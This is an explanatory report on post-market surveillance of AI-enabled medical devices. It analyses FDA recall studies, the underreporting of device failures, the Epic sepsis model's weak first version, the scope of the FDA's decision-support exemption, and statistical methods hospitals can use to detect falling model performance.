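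Counting devices does not fully solve the problem, because each entry on the FDA's list is an authorization, and a manufacturer may have several authorizations for related products that share code. A single bug could then add several devices to the number recalled.

A few products also account for many of the recalls. In the study of 691 devices, one product had 27 of the 113 recalls, and the top four had 54 in total. Percentages of recalls can therefore depend heavily on the practices of a few manufacturers. The percentage of devices recalled better shows how widespread recalls are, and it is fairly consistent across the studies, at about 5 or 6 percent.

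Many recalls are only corrections, which leave the device on the market. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of their 182 recalls were still open when they finished collecting data in November 2024, including 20 open for more than three years. Some customers may still have had the faulty version, or the fault may have been corrected but the FDA had not finished the paperwork.

### The first year after clearance

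Lee and colleagues found that 79 of the 182 recalls, or 43.4 percent, began within a year of the device's clearance. Most devices were never recalled, so the share of all devices recalled within a year was much smaller, about 3.4 percent by the same study's estimate.

The 43 percent figure is also high partly because so many AI-enabled devices are new. If the FDA cleared a device six months ago, any recall so far must have come in its first year. Suppose 300 devices have been on the market for one year and 100 for five years, and that every device has the same small risk of a recall each year. The 400 devices have together spent 400 years in their first year on the market, and the 100 older ones have spent another 400 years in their second to fifth years. Half of all recalls would then fall in the first year, even though a device is no more likely to be recalled in that year than in any later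 one.

The same problem affects the study's comparison with other devices. Lee and colleagues write that the 43 percent is about double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. The 510(k) figure comes from Dubin and colleagues, who studied devices from 2008 to 2017. Those devices generally had more time to accumulate late recalls, so the difference may be due more to the age of the devices than to AI.

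To find out whether the risk of recall falls with age, researchers need to compare the recalls at each age with the number of devices that have reached that age. Lee and colleagues did this with a Kaplan-Meier analysis, a standard method for handling data on devices observed for different lengths of time. A device that had been on the market for two years counted only toward the estimates for its first two years. They estimated that 96.6 percent of devices went without a recall for one year, 93.5 percent for three years and 91.8 percent for five.

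These figures give the average yearly risk of a first recall for devices that have not had one:

| Time since clearance | No recall at the start | No recall at the end | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 96.6% | 93.5% | 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 93.5% | 91.8% | 0.9% |

So the risk of a recall does fall with time on the market. It is about twice as high in the first year as in each of the next two, and nearly four times as high as in the fourth and fifth. The estimated risk over five years is 8.2 percent, but only 6.3 percent of devices had had a recall by late 2024 because many had not yet been on the market for five years.

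One likely reason for the decline is that early users find the most obvious faults. Another is that the least reliable products have their first recall early and are then excluded from the later figures, so the remaining products are more reliable on average. The later figures also depend on older devices, which may differ from recent ones. Time is measured from clearance, which may not be when the product went on sale. If a company obtains a new clearance to add AI to a scanner it has sold for years, a recall soon afterward may concern a part that hospitals already had.

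### Recalls and clinical studies

Many AI-enabled devices reach the market without a published clinical study. Lee and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both found more recalls among these devices, and both suggest that better evidence before sale could help. Lee's team proposes requiring prospective studies, or clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies more data. Either measure would prevent recalls only if weak testing causes them.

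Testing a program on patients from several hospitals before sale could plausibly prevent some recalls. The manufacturer may discover, for example, that the program misreads images from one make of scanner, and fix a fault that would otherwise require a recall.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported validation had higher odds of a recall than the rest, with an odds ratio of 2.8 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for this difference. If 10 of 100 devices have a recall, the odds are 10 to 90. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, and for uncommon events such as recalls it is close to the ratio of the risks.

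This estimate adjusts for the medical specialty, whether the manufacturer was a public company, and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020. It does not adjust for whether the device included hardware.

Ren and colleagues did include hardware. Before any adjustment, the differences in their data were large:

| Type of device | Devices | With a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
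| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Public file does not specify | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Standalone software | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to have had a recall as devices with one. Counting devices with unspecified study status as having no study gives an unadjusted odds ratio of 3.1, close to the 2.8 that Lee and colleagues found.

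After adjustment, the link with clinical studies was much weaker. Ren and colleagues measured it with hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 would mean that, at any given time, devices not yet recalled in one group were having first recalls at twice the rate of those in the other. Devices whose files did not specify whether there had been a study had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had a study.

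The 95 percent credible interval for this ratio was 0.84 to 3.52, which means the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. The risk could be anywhere from 16 percent lower to about three and a half times as high. The team still counted the result as evidence of a higher risk, because it required only an 80 percent probability that the ratio was above 1.

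The 1.39 applies to devices whose files did not specify whether there was a study. The paper's risk estimates suggest a similarly modest difference for devices known to have had none. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7 percent with a study, 4.9 percent without one, and 5.4 percent if the file did not specify. The intervals around these estimates overlap heavily.

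The result for hardware was much clearer. Devices that combined software with hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45 compared with standalone software, and the whole credible interval, from 1.92 to 10.66, was above 1.

### How hardware could explain the pattern

Hardware may confound the association between missing clinical studies and recalls, because it can make both more likely. A company that adds an image-sharpening model to an MRI scanner can often support its application with laboratory measurements and sample images, so the application may contain no clinical study. The scanner also has many parts that can break. If the company later recalls it because of the grease in its moving parts, a clinical study of the model would not have prevented the recall.

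*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found that 399 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list (24.7 percent) fall under codes for imaging systems, such as CT, MRI and ultrasound machines. The AI in these machines typically reduces noise or positions the patient and does not produce a separate diagnosis.

Hardware probably does not explain the whole difference in recall rates between devices without a clinical study (7.8 percent) and devices with one (2.6 percent). Suppose that having a study made no difference, so that 12.1 percent of devices with hardware and 2.1 percent of standalone programs had recalls whether or not they had been studied. To produce the overall rates, hardware would have to be part of about 57 percent of the devices without a study but only about 5 percent of those with one, and the real split is unlikely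 to be that extreme.

The adjusted figure of 1.39 may also be too low. Ren and colleagues adjusted for the problems that users and manufacturers had reported with each device. If weak testing leads to faults, which lead to reports and then to a recall, comparing devices with similar reports removes part of the effect of weak testing. Their statistical method also pulls weak associations toward no effect. That is a sensible precaution with more than 30 variables and only 43 recalled devices, but it can shrink real effects too.

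### Company size and diligence

Public companies made 53.2 percent of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 91.8 percent of the recalls and 98.7 percent of the recalled units. The odds ratio of recall for devices from public companies was 5.9 (confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). The team suggests that investor pressure to launch products quickly may be responsible, but notes that this needs further study.

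One less worrying explanation is that ownership may partly be a proxy for hardware, since the largest makers of scanners, including Siemens Healthineers and GE HealthCare, are public companies. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, and Ren and colleagues did not adjust for ownership, so neither study can separate the two.

Large companies also tend to have more customers. If a fault affects one scan in 10,000, a hospital that scans 1,000 patients a year may never see it, while a company with hundreds of such customers should hear about it within weeks. A small company's product could be just as faulty and have no recall. Large companies may also have more staff to investigate complaints, and lawyers who advise them to treat a correction as a recall when it is unclear whether it counts as one.

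A company's diligence could bias the results for clinical studies in either direction. For example, a careful company may test its product well before sale and also be quick to recall it, which would make clinical studies look less protective than they are. Some devices in the "no reported validation" group may also have had good evidence that their public summaries left out.

### Problem reports that may follow a recall

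Ren and colleagues also combined adverse event reports from MAUDE with field safety notices from 18 European countries to examine whether particular kinds of reported problem were associated with recalls. The hazard ratio for recall was 3.33 (credible interval 0.97 to 10.71) for problems with how people used a device and 3.09 (0.90 to 12.87) for problems with too little information to classify. For devices that appeared only in the European notices, it was 4.28 (1.01 to 13.10), compared with devices that appeared in neither source.

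These results do not show that problem reports can predict recalls, because the analysis recorded whether anyone had reported a given problem by August 2024, not whether they had done so before the recall. A recall can itself lead to reports, for example if the notice asks customers to report problems, as Acclarent's did for TruDi. A researcher who ignored the dates could mistake those reports for early warnings.

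The European notices are even less independent, because a notice may announce the same corrective action that the FDA lists as a recall. In that case, the notice is another record of the recall rather than a predictor of it.

The study's more dramatic estimates should therefore not be read as forecasts. For a device with a use problem reported in a European notice and no information about a clinical study, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 52.6 percent, with a credible interval of 10.4 to 99.3 percent. That interval is so wide that the estimate would be of little practical use even without the timing problem.

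A better test of whether weak validation causes recalls would compare only standalone programs, use reports dated before each recall, and separate model faults from ordinary bugs. At present there are too few cases for this, because only 14 of the 664 standalone programs had recalls. Even if weak validation doubled the risk, the difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Researchers found no public warning for many of the recalls. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching adverse event report or European notice. In the study of 691 devices, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no linked adverse event report. The searches probably missed some reports. In other cases, the manufacturer may have found the fault in its own tests or received complaints that it was not legally required to report.

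## Failures that produce no report

Most AI-enabled devices have no public record of any problem. Ren and colleagues found no MAUDE report or European field safety notice for 826 of the 903 devices they studied (91 percent). Some of those devices may work well, but some failures of a learned model would produce no report even if every hospital and manufacturer followed the rules.

### Failures visible only across a group

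*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* argues that many problems with AI-enabled devices, perhaps most, do not fit the FDA's definition of a malfunction, which applies to single events. Its main example is a program that estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that doesn't make the program wrong, because one in five patients with this score should be healthy.

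Suppose the program gives 100 patients an 80 percent risk of having the disease, and only 30 of them have it. If the program were well calibrated, about 80 would have it, with a standard deviation of 4 (the square root of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2). Thirty is 12.5 standard deviations too low, so the program is badly miscalibrated. But no single one of the 70 healthy patients is evidence of a malfunction.

An error this large would show up in a much smaller group if someone combined the results. If a well-calibrated program gave each of ten patients an 80 percent chance of disease, three or fewer would have it less than once in a thousand times. Smaller errors are harder to see. If the true rate were 70 percent, a doctor with ten such patients would see about seven cases instead of eight and have no reason to suspect an error. Even among 100 patients, 70 or fewer cases would occur by chance about 1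 percent of the time if the program were well calibrated.

A miscalibrated program can still cause injuries that someone has to report. One of the 70 healthy patients, for example, might have a complication from an unnecessary biopsy. But even with a well-calibrated program, one in five patients who score 80 percent would be healthy, so a report of this one injury would not show the FDA that the scores were wrong.

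Drift can also go unreported. In the study's examples, a hospital uses a triage tool tested on general patients to manage the intensive care queue, and older, thinner men use a glucose program trained on obese younger men. Neither change is an adverse event, so there is nothing to report until a patient is affected.

Even then, the individual errors look ordinary. Suppose a program's sensitivity falls from 90 to 80 percent, and a radiologist sees five patients a month with the disease. The program used to miss one of that radiologist's patients every two months, and now it misses one a month. The radiologist could easily put the extra misses down to bad luck.

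A performance gap between patient subgroups can be just as hard to see. The study describes a hypothetical skin cancer program that relies too heavily on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms in paler patients. A dermatologist who removes a harmless mole sees only one false alarm. To find the pattern, someone has to compare false alarm rates across skin tones, or compare the program's results for two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way.

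Some failures involve no wrong output. Doctors may ignore a triage tool that does not help them work faster. They have no reason to call this a malfunction, so the manufacturer may never hear of it, and patients get none of the benefit that justified buying the tool. A program can also present a correct result in a form that people misread. The study mentions a diabetes program that states risk as log odds. A doctor could read a value of 0.5 as a 50 percent probability, when it means about 62 percent.

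The study does not measure how common any of these problems are. Its claim that they may be the majority is plausible for programs that produce probabilities, but less convincing for programs that flag a visible abnormality, because a doctor who reads the same image can recognize an individual miss.

### From a missed finding to a report

Even a visible miss reaches MAUDE only if several people pass it along. Suppose hospitals use a program on one million scans, 1 percent of patients have the disease and the program's sensitivity is 90 percent. All the rates in the table below are also assumptions. The program would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 patients with the disease and miss 1,000.

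The table follows the 1,000 misses through four steps under three sets of assumed rates, with the number that remain after each step.

| Step | Low reporting | Middle | High reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone discovers the disease | 25% (250) | 50% (500) | 80% (800) |
| Someone traces the miss to the software | 10% (25) | 20% (100) | 50% (400) |
| Someone judges it reportable | 25% (about 6) | 50% (50) | 80% (320) |
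| Someone files a report | 10% (fewer than 1) | 20% (10) | 50% (160) |

The same 1,000 misses by the same program could therefore lead to 160 reports or none. None of the rates in the middle column is especially low, but together they leave 99 percent of the misses unreported.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to changes in performance. If sensitivity fell to 80 percent, the device would miss 2,000 patients, and the middle rates would produce 20 reports instead of ten. But if staff also became half as likely to file, the count would stay at ten while the number of missed patients doubled.

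The steps are not independent in practice. When stroke-alert software misses a blockage, the radiologist who reads the scan will usually find it, perhaps before the patient suffers harm that the hospital would have to report. In screening, a missed cancer may go undiscovered until it causes symptoms. By then, the harm may be serious, but the scan is old and few people will think to check what the software did with it.

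The table also leaves out false alarms. If we further assume a specificity of 90 percent, the program would raise 99,000 of them in the same million scans. Most would take up a little of a radiologist's time, and hardly anyone would report them.

### How much goes unreported

Several studies have measured underreporting of medical device problems or of harm in hospitals, though none concerns AI. The most direct is *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. GAO asked a nationally representative sample of hospitals about problems with ten types of device during 1984. Staff described more than 1,000 problems, 99 percent of which had never reached the FDA.

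About half of the device problems had not been reported to anyone outside the hospital, including the manufacturer. Hospitals were no more likely to report problems that injured a patient, and told an outside organization about fewer than half of them. Slightly more than half of the health professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a reporting system.

Staff already knew about all of these problems and had connected them with a device, so the 99 percent loss corresponds to the last two steps in the table, where 2.5 percent of misses remain even in the low-reporting column. But the 99 percent figure is from a time when hospitals had no duty to report, and many of the problems were too minor to require a report today.

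Later evidence suggests that the duty to report did not end underreporting. In 2016, the FDA checked 17 hospitals and found many events that the hospitals should have reported but had not, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Some staff did not know the reporting rules or had not been trained in them. The head of the FDA's device division wrote that these hospitals were probably typical, with "limited to no reporting to FDA or to the manufacturers".

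Federal inspectors found that hospitals' own incident systems also missed six of every seven cases of patient harm, according to RAPS's *86% of Adverse Patient Events Go Unreported in Hospitals* (2012). That figure covers all kinds of harm, including infections and medication errors.

Reporting can rise sharply when someone encourages it. The FDA set up MedSun, a network mainly of hospitals, to counter underreporting. GAO gives a figure of 0.045 reports per hospital before the network and about 7.5 per hospital a year within it, a rise of more than 160-fold if both figures are annual. Hospitals that join may be unusually diligent, but more faults in their devices are unlikely to explain a rise that large.

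Reporting rates can also differ between similar products. Trials and registries have found that implanted defibrillators give unnecessary shocks at similar rates whether their wire runs under the skin or through a vein. In MAUDE, the estimated rates were 3.5 percent for devices with the wire under the skin and 0.2 percent for those with the wire in a vein. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us* (Monkhouse, Lambiase and Ahsan, 2025) suggests that doctors are more likely to deal with problems in the vein devices without involving the manufacturer. Comparing two AI products by their reports could be misleading for the same reason.

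### Image-reading software with almost no reports

The consultancy Hardian Health searched the FDA's data for reports and recalls of standalone AI software. In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, it lists ten product codes, covering 244 devices, that had no reports or recalls. These devices include 83 for triage, 32 for detecting or diagnosing suspected cancer, and nine for finding fractures.

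The claim that there are no reports at all is slightly too strong. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* lists two reports, one malfunction and one injury, under QAS, the code for triage software such as stroke-alert programs. It also lists seven reports under a code for software that predicts low blood pressure, where Hardian Health found one. Hardian Health's search was meant to cover every year, so it should have found at least as many.

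The FDA's own data are inconclusive. In June 2026, the FDA's *TPLC* page for product code QAS, which collects the records for that code, showed 65 clearances and no reports or recalls. But the page can be limited by date, and it showed fewer devices than Hardian Health counted, so it probably left out earlier years. The FDA's page for lung CT detection software also showed no reports or recalls. The safest conclusion is that these codes have very few reports and that at least one code has some.

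Summary reporting does not explain the shortage of reports. The FDA lets manufacturers combine malfunctions of some devices in one report, but not malfunctions of triage software or of software for detecting and diagnosing suspected cancers.

Hardian Health considers three explanations: nobody uses the devices, they never fail, or nobody reports their failures. It favors the third.

Low use probably explains some of the lack of reports. A clearance does not mean that any hospital bought the product, and some of the 244 may have few customers. But low use cannot be the full explanation, at least for stroke software, because the FDA's 2022 letter drew on information from the use of these programs in practice. The letter also encouraged doctors to report any problems with them.

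Perfect performance is not a credible explanation for an absence of failure reports. The stroke program in the 2026 clearance file missed 18.6 percent of blockages in the manufacturer's test. Healio's *RapidAI may be more accurate than VizAI in detecting large vessel occlusion* (2025) describes a comparison of two stroke programs on patients' scans, in which one detected blockages that the other had missed.

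A rough calculation suggests that few of these misses are reported. If one scan in ten shows a blockage, a program with that sensitivity would miss about 18,600 blockages in a million scans. Even at the low reporting rates in the table, those misses would produce about 12 reports. At the same rates, two reports would correspond to only about 170,000 scans, which seems too few for all the triage software in American hospitals over several years. Either the true reporting rates are lower still, or reporting is not required for most of these misses.

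The second possibility deserves more weight than Hardian Health gives it. The consultancy argues that a missed cancer should always be reportable because the patient could be seriously harmed. That argument is strong when a doctor relied on the software, but weaker when a triage program's miss left a scan in the ordinary queue and a radiologist read it a few minutes later.

The best evidence of underreporting comes from the few companies that report often. Three codes account for 379 of the 388 reports in Hardian Health's table. One covers blood-flow software from HeartFlow, which regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives. Another covers radiotherapy planning, where the maker of RayStation reported more than 90 small issues itself. Other companies could presumably find errors by looking in the same way. The comparison is inexact, though, because doctors can check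 HeartFlow's estimates during a later heart procedure, and an error in a radiation plan is potentially more dangerous than a late alert.

The absence of recalls is less surprising. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 2.1 percent of standalone programs, which would suggest about five recalled devices among 244. But all 55 recalls in Hardian Health's table involve radiotherapy planning or general image processing, and software that does one narrow task may have fewer ordinary bugs to correct.

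The evidence suggests that underreporting is the main reason for the lack of reports, and that many misses cause too little harm to require one. An empty record does not prove that a device is safe. Between 1991 and 2014, the FDA cleared 25 applications for power morcellators, tools that cut up tissue during surgery. The tools could spread an undetected cancer, and hundreds of women were injured or died, according to *Marcia Crosse* in The Cancer Letter. Years passed before the FDA received its first report.

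### A sepsis model that hospitals tested themselves

Research, rather than device reports, revealed the best-known failure of a medical prediction model. In 2018, Epic Systems, an electronic health record software company, released a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although they had no FDA clearance file to consult.

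In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

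The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. Doctors would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

Part of the gap came from the test method. The researchers used a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a doctor had acted. Both choices made the test harder, but the second also made it more realistic, because a warning is of little use once treatment has begun.

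Later studies confirmed that the first version of Epic's sepsis model was weak. TechTarget reports that a review of research published up to August 2025 found an average AUROC of 0.65. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

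In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits at another health system, where doctors did not see its scores.

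| Test | Version | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7 to 14% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 0.89 | 11% |

The second version is clearly better, and this time the results are close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The last column is harder to compare across studies because it depends on each hospital's alert threshold. Wong and colleagues set it to catch 60 percent of cases, while Dutta and colleagues' result is for a threshold that caught 82 percent.

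The averages also hide some weaknesses. Wong and colleagues had to leave out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable. In Michigan, those patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases. With the alert threshold set to catch 60 percent of the remaining cases, the model would flag only about 42 of every 100 sepsis patients there. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

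In the study by Dutta and colleagues, about two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis. Among those admitted to the hospital, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all patients. The overall figure is higher partly because it includes many patients who were easy to tell apart from those with sepsis.

By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations still used the first version, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second, according to figures Epic gave Wong and colleagues. Every customer might have learned of the problem through a recall, but researchers can only publish their results and hope hospitals act on them.

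### Where the FDA draws the line

The exemption of some decision support software from device rules dates from 2016. The FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests on samples, or patterns and signals from other equipment.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
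- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The first condition rules out image-reading software, including every stroke-alert program that analyzes scans. A program that compares a patient's prescriptions with a published guideline and shows the relevant passage could qualify. It is less clear whether prediction models that use health records qualify, because a doctor may see a score without being able to tell how the model arrived at it.

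The FDA has loosened its interpretation somewhat. Critics complained that its 2022 guidance added conditions that were not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced that guidance in January 2026 with the current version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It now intends to ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, National Law Review reports.

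The new guidance also drops a line that excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that several of the guidance's examples still treat such software as a device, so some readers were wrong to conclude that urgent alerts could now be exempt. Those examples include alerts for stroke and sepsis, according to CITI Program, which provides research training. A sepsis model like Epic's would therefore probably count as a device under the current guidance. But the guidance only explains how the FDA interprets the law, and does not itself trigger a review of models already in use.

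Manufacturers of exempt software have no duty to send the FDA device reports. Congress instead requires a report on the benefits and risks of exempt software every two years. In the 2024 edition, which covers July 2022 to July 2024, the FDA found more benefits than risks. The report lists three adverse events for decision support but gives no rate (McCarty, 2024, *FDA recounts problems with CDS, but no denominator offered*). The FDA drew on interviews, published research, public comments and adverse event reports, so it could include only problems that someone had already noticed and described.

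## Measuring a deployed model's performance directly

A hospital can check a program's output against the true diagnoses for a defined set of cases to find problems that may never reach MAUDE, such as a gradual fall in sensitivity. This active monitoring needs good records, enough cases and reliable diagnoses.

### The monitoring loop

The hospital needs a log of every use of the program, including scans where it found nothing and scans it failed to process. Each entry should give the date, the software version, the output, the scanner, and the patient's age, sex and any other characteristic that defines a subgroup the hospital wants to check. Staff add the true diagnosis when they learn it.

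In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used 29,766 head CT scans from 14 hospitals to check a commercial program that detects bleeding in the brain. Their system did not record how many scans the program failed to process. If a program tends to fail to process difficult scans, leaving them out makes it look more accurate than it is.

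The hospital then compares the results with a baseline, preferably its own from when it installed the program. It should decide in advance how large a drop in performance will trigger an investigation, because a bad month is easy to explain away afterward. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, approved guidance on these steps in 2026. According to ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), a practice should keep an inventory of its AI tools and their versions, test each tool locally before use, monitor it for drift, and set rules for when to stop using it.

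When an alarm goes off, staff should first check the log and the diagnoses, since a change in how radiologists word their reports can look like a change in the program. They can then sort the misses by scanner, software version and patient group. If most come from one new scanner, the hospital can stop sending that scanner's images to the program while the manufacturer works on a fix, then keep measuring to see whether the fix worked.

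Switching the program off can be unsafe. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses AI tools that check the output of other clinical AI, warns that disabling a tool that routes urgent cases may remove a safeguard, and recommends checking first that the fallback works. If a hospital turns off its stroke program, every scan showing a blockage goes back into the ordinary queue, so someone has to make sure radiologists read that queue quickly.

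### How many cases it takes

Suppose a program had a sensitivity of 90 percent when the hospital installed it, and the hospital wants to know whether it has fallen to 80 percent. The hospital accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The usual formula gives the number of patients with the disease that it needs to check:

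n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent and the 80 percent. Among 69 patients, the hospital would expect about seven misses at the old sensitivity and 14 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 12. (Misses come in whole numbers, so that cutoff actually gives a 4 percent chance of a false alarm and a 75 percent chance of detecting the fall.)

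All 69 patients must have the disease. The hospital therefore needs about 6,900 scans if 1 percent of scanned patients have it, or 690 if 10 percent do, as in the stroke example.

Smaller falls, and falls within a subgroup, take many more scans to detect. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 85 percent takes about 252 patients with the disease, or 25,200 scans at 1 percent prevalence. Detecting the original ten-point fall in a subgroup that makes up a fifth of patients takes about 34,500 scans. These figures assume that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate the baseline from its own cases, detecting the ten-point fall across all patients takes about 157 patients with the disease before the change and another 157 after it.

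A fall in specificity is much easier to detect than a fall in sensitivity, because most patients are healthy. Detecting a drop in specificity from 90 to 80 percent takes 69 healthy patients, and a busy scanner may image that many in a few days. A hospital could therefore notice a rise in false alarms long before it could notice an equal rise in missed disease.

A fixed cutoff that ignores sample size can mistake chance variation for a decline in performance. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a prototype that compared 18 image-reading models' results on new data with their earlier test results, and retrained a model if any measure fell by more than 5 percent. It retrained eight models, but for six of them the researchers had split the data at random, so there was no change over time to detect.

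### A running alarm

A hospital that waits for 69 confirmed cases before looking at the results may miss a sudden collapse for months. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates a score after every confirmed case instead:

S = max(0, previous S + log-likelihood ratio)

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the latest result fits the lower sensitivity of 80 percent than the old sensitivity of 90 percent. A miss is twice as likely at the lower sensitivity (20 against 10 percent), so it adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, to the score. A detection is slightly less likely (80 against 90 percent), so it subtracts 0.12. The score never goes below zero, so a long run of detections can't push it to negative values that would delay a later alarm.

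About six detections cancel out one miss. Three misses in a row raise the score from zero to 2.08, enough to set off an alarm if the threshold is 2. The table gives the average number of patients with the disease before an alarm, starting from a score of zero.

| Alarm threshold | Before a false alarm, if sensitivity is still 90% | Before a true alarm, if sensitivity has fallen to 80% |
|---|---|---|
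| 2 | About 180 | About 32 |
| 3 | About 630 | About 53 |
| 4 | About 1,800 | About 74 |

A hospital with 100 confirmed cases a year and a threshold of 3 would have a false alarm about once every six years and detect the fall after about six months. With a threshold of 2, it would detect the fall after about four months but have a false alarm about every two years. The better choice depends on how much harm the extra misses would do and how much work an investigation takes.

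Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), researchers at the FDA and several universities, tested the same trade-off in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*. They simulated a fall in a program's average daily performance from 0.86 to 0.83, which is small compared with normal day-to-day variation. Their most sensitive setting detected the fall in about 26 days, with a false alarm every 404 days on average. The least sensitive took 424 days, but its false alarms came more than 170 years apart. Prathapan has also described a tool, AIM-CU, that chooses the settings from the false alarm rate a hospital can accept and then estimates the detection delay.

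A chart can also raise an alarm because the patients have changed, for example if a hospital starts receiving patients with milder strokes. Risk-adjusted charts account for this by using a higher expected miss rate for patients whose disease is harder to detect. In simulations of a breast cancer program, *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a CUSUM to track sensitivity as the mix of patients shifted toward particular subgroups.

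### When the true diagnosis is late or missing

All of these calculations require the hospital to know who had the disease. A radiologist's report may confirm or rule out a brain bleed within an hour, but a cancer that both the program and the radiologist missed may take years to appear. The chart then shows how the program performed years ago, perhaps in a version the hospital no longer uses.

A more serious problem arises if doctors mainly investigate the patients the program flagged. Suppose a program with 80 percent sensitivity reads scans from 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. It flags 80 of those 100, and follow-up tests confirm them all. Of the 20 it missed, only five return with symptoms before the hospital calculates the program's sensitivity. The hospital counts 80 detections among 85 known cases, which gives a sensitivity of 94 percent.

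The remedy is to check a random sample of the patients the program did not flag. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for programs that would report normal X-rays in the UK without a radiologist, since nobody would otherwise look at those images. But this takes considerable work because misses are rare among unflagged patients. If the program in the example has a specificity of 90 percent, it would leave about 8,900 patients unflagged, and checking 10 percent of them would mean rereading roughly 900 scans to find, on average, about two of the 20 misses. About one time in eight, the sample would contain no misses.

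A hospital can avoid this work by tracking only the positive predictive value, the proportion of flagged patients who have the disease. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used across the Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse, because positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. For a model with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, half of the alerts are correct when 10 percent of patients have the disease, and about a third are correct when 5 percent do.

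Treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and a program flags 80 of them. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 30. The hospital's records then show 70 cases of sepsis, 50 of them flagged, which gives a sensitivity of 71 percent instead of 80. The 30 patients whose sepsis was prevented count as false alarms, so the program's measured sensitivity falls as doctors prevent more of the cases it flags. One solution is to run the program for a while without showing doctors its scores, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model, but patients then lose any benefit the program would have provided during the test.

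Imaging programs have less of this problem, because a bleed or a blockage is visible on the original scan whatever the doctors do next, but they can have the opposite one. In the study by Flanders and colleagues, the radiologists could see the program's result while they dictated their reports. If a radiologist overlooks a bleed because the program did not flag it, the report matches the program's result, and their shared mistake is recorded as a correct result.

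### What hospital audits have found

Many hospitals do not do this kind of monitoring. Ten participants in a 2025 interview study, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, did not monitor their AI. Among those who did, a common method was to compare its output with radiology reports by hand.

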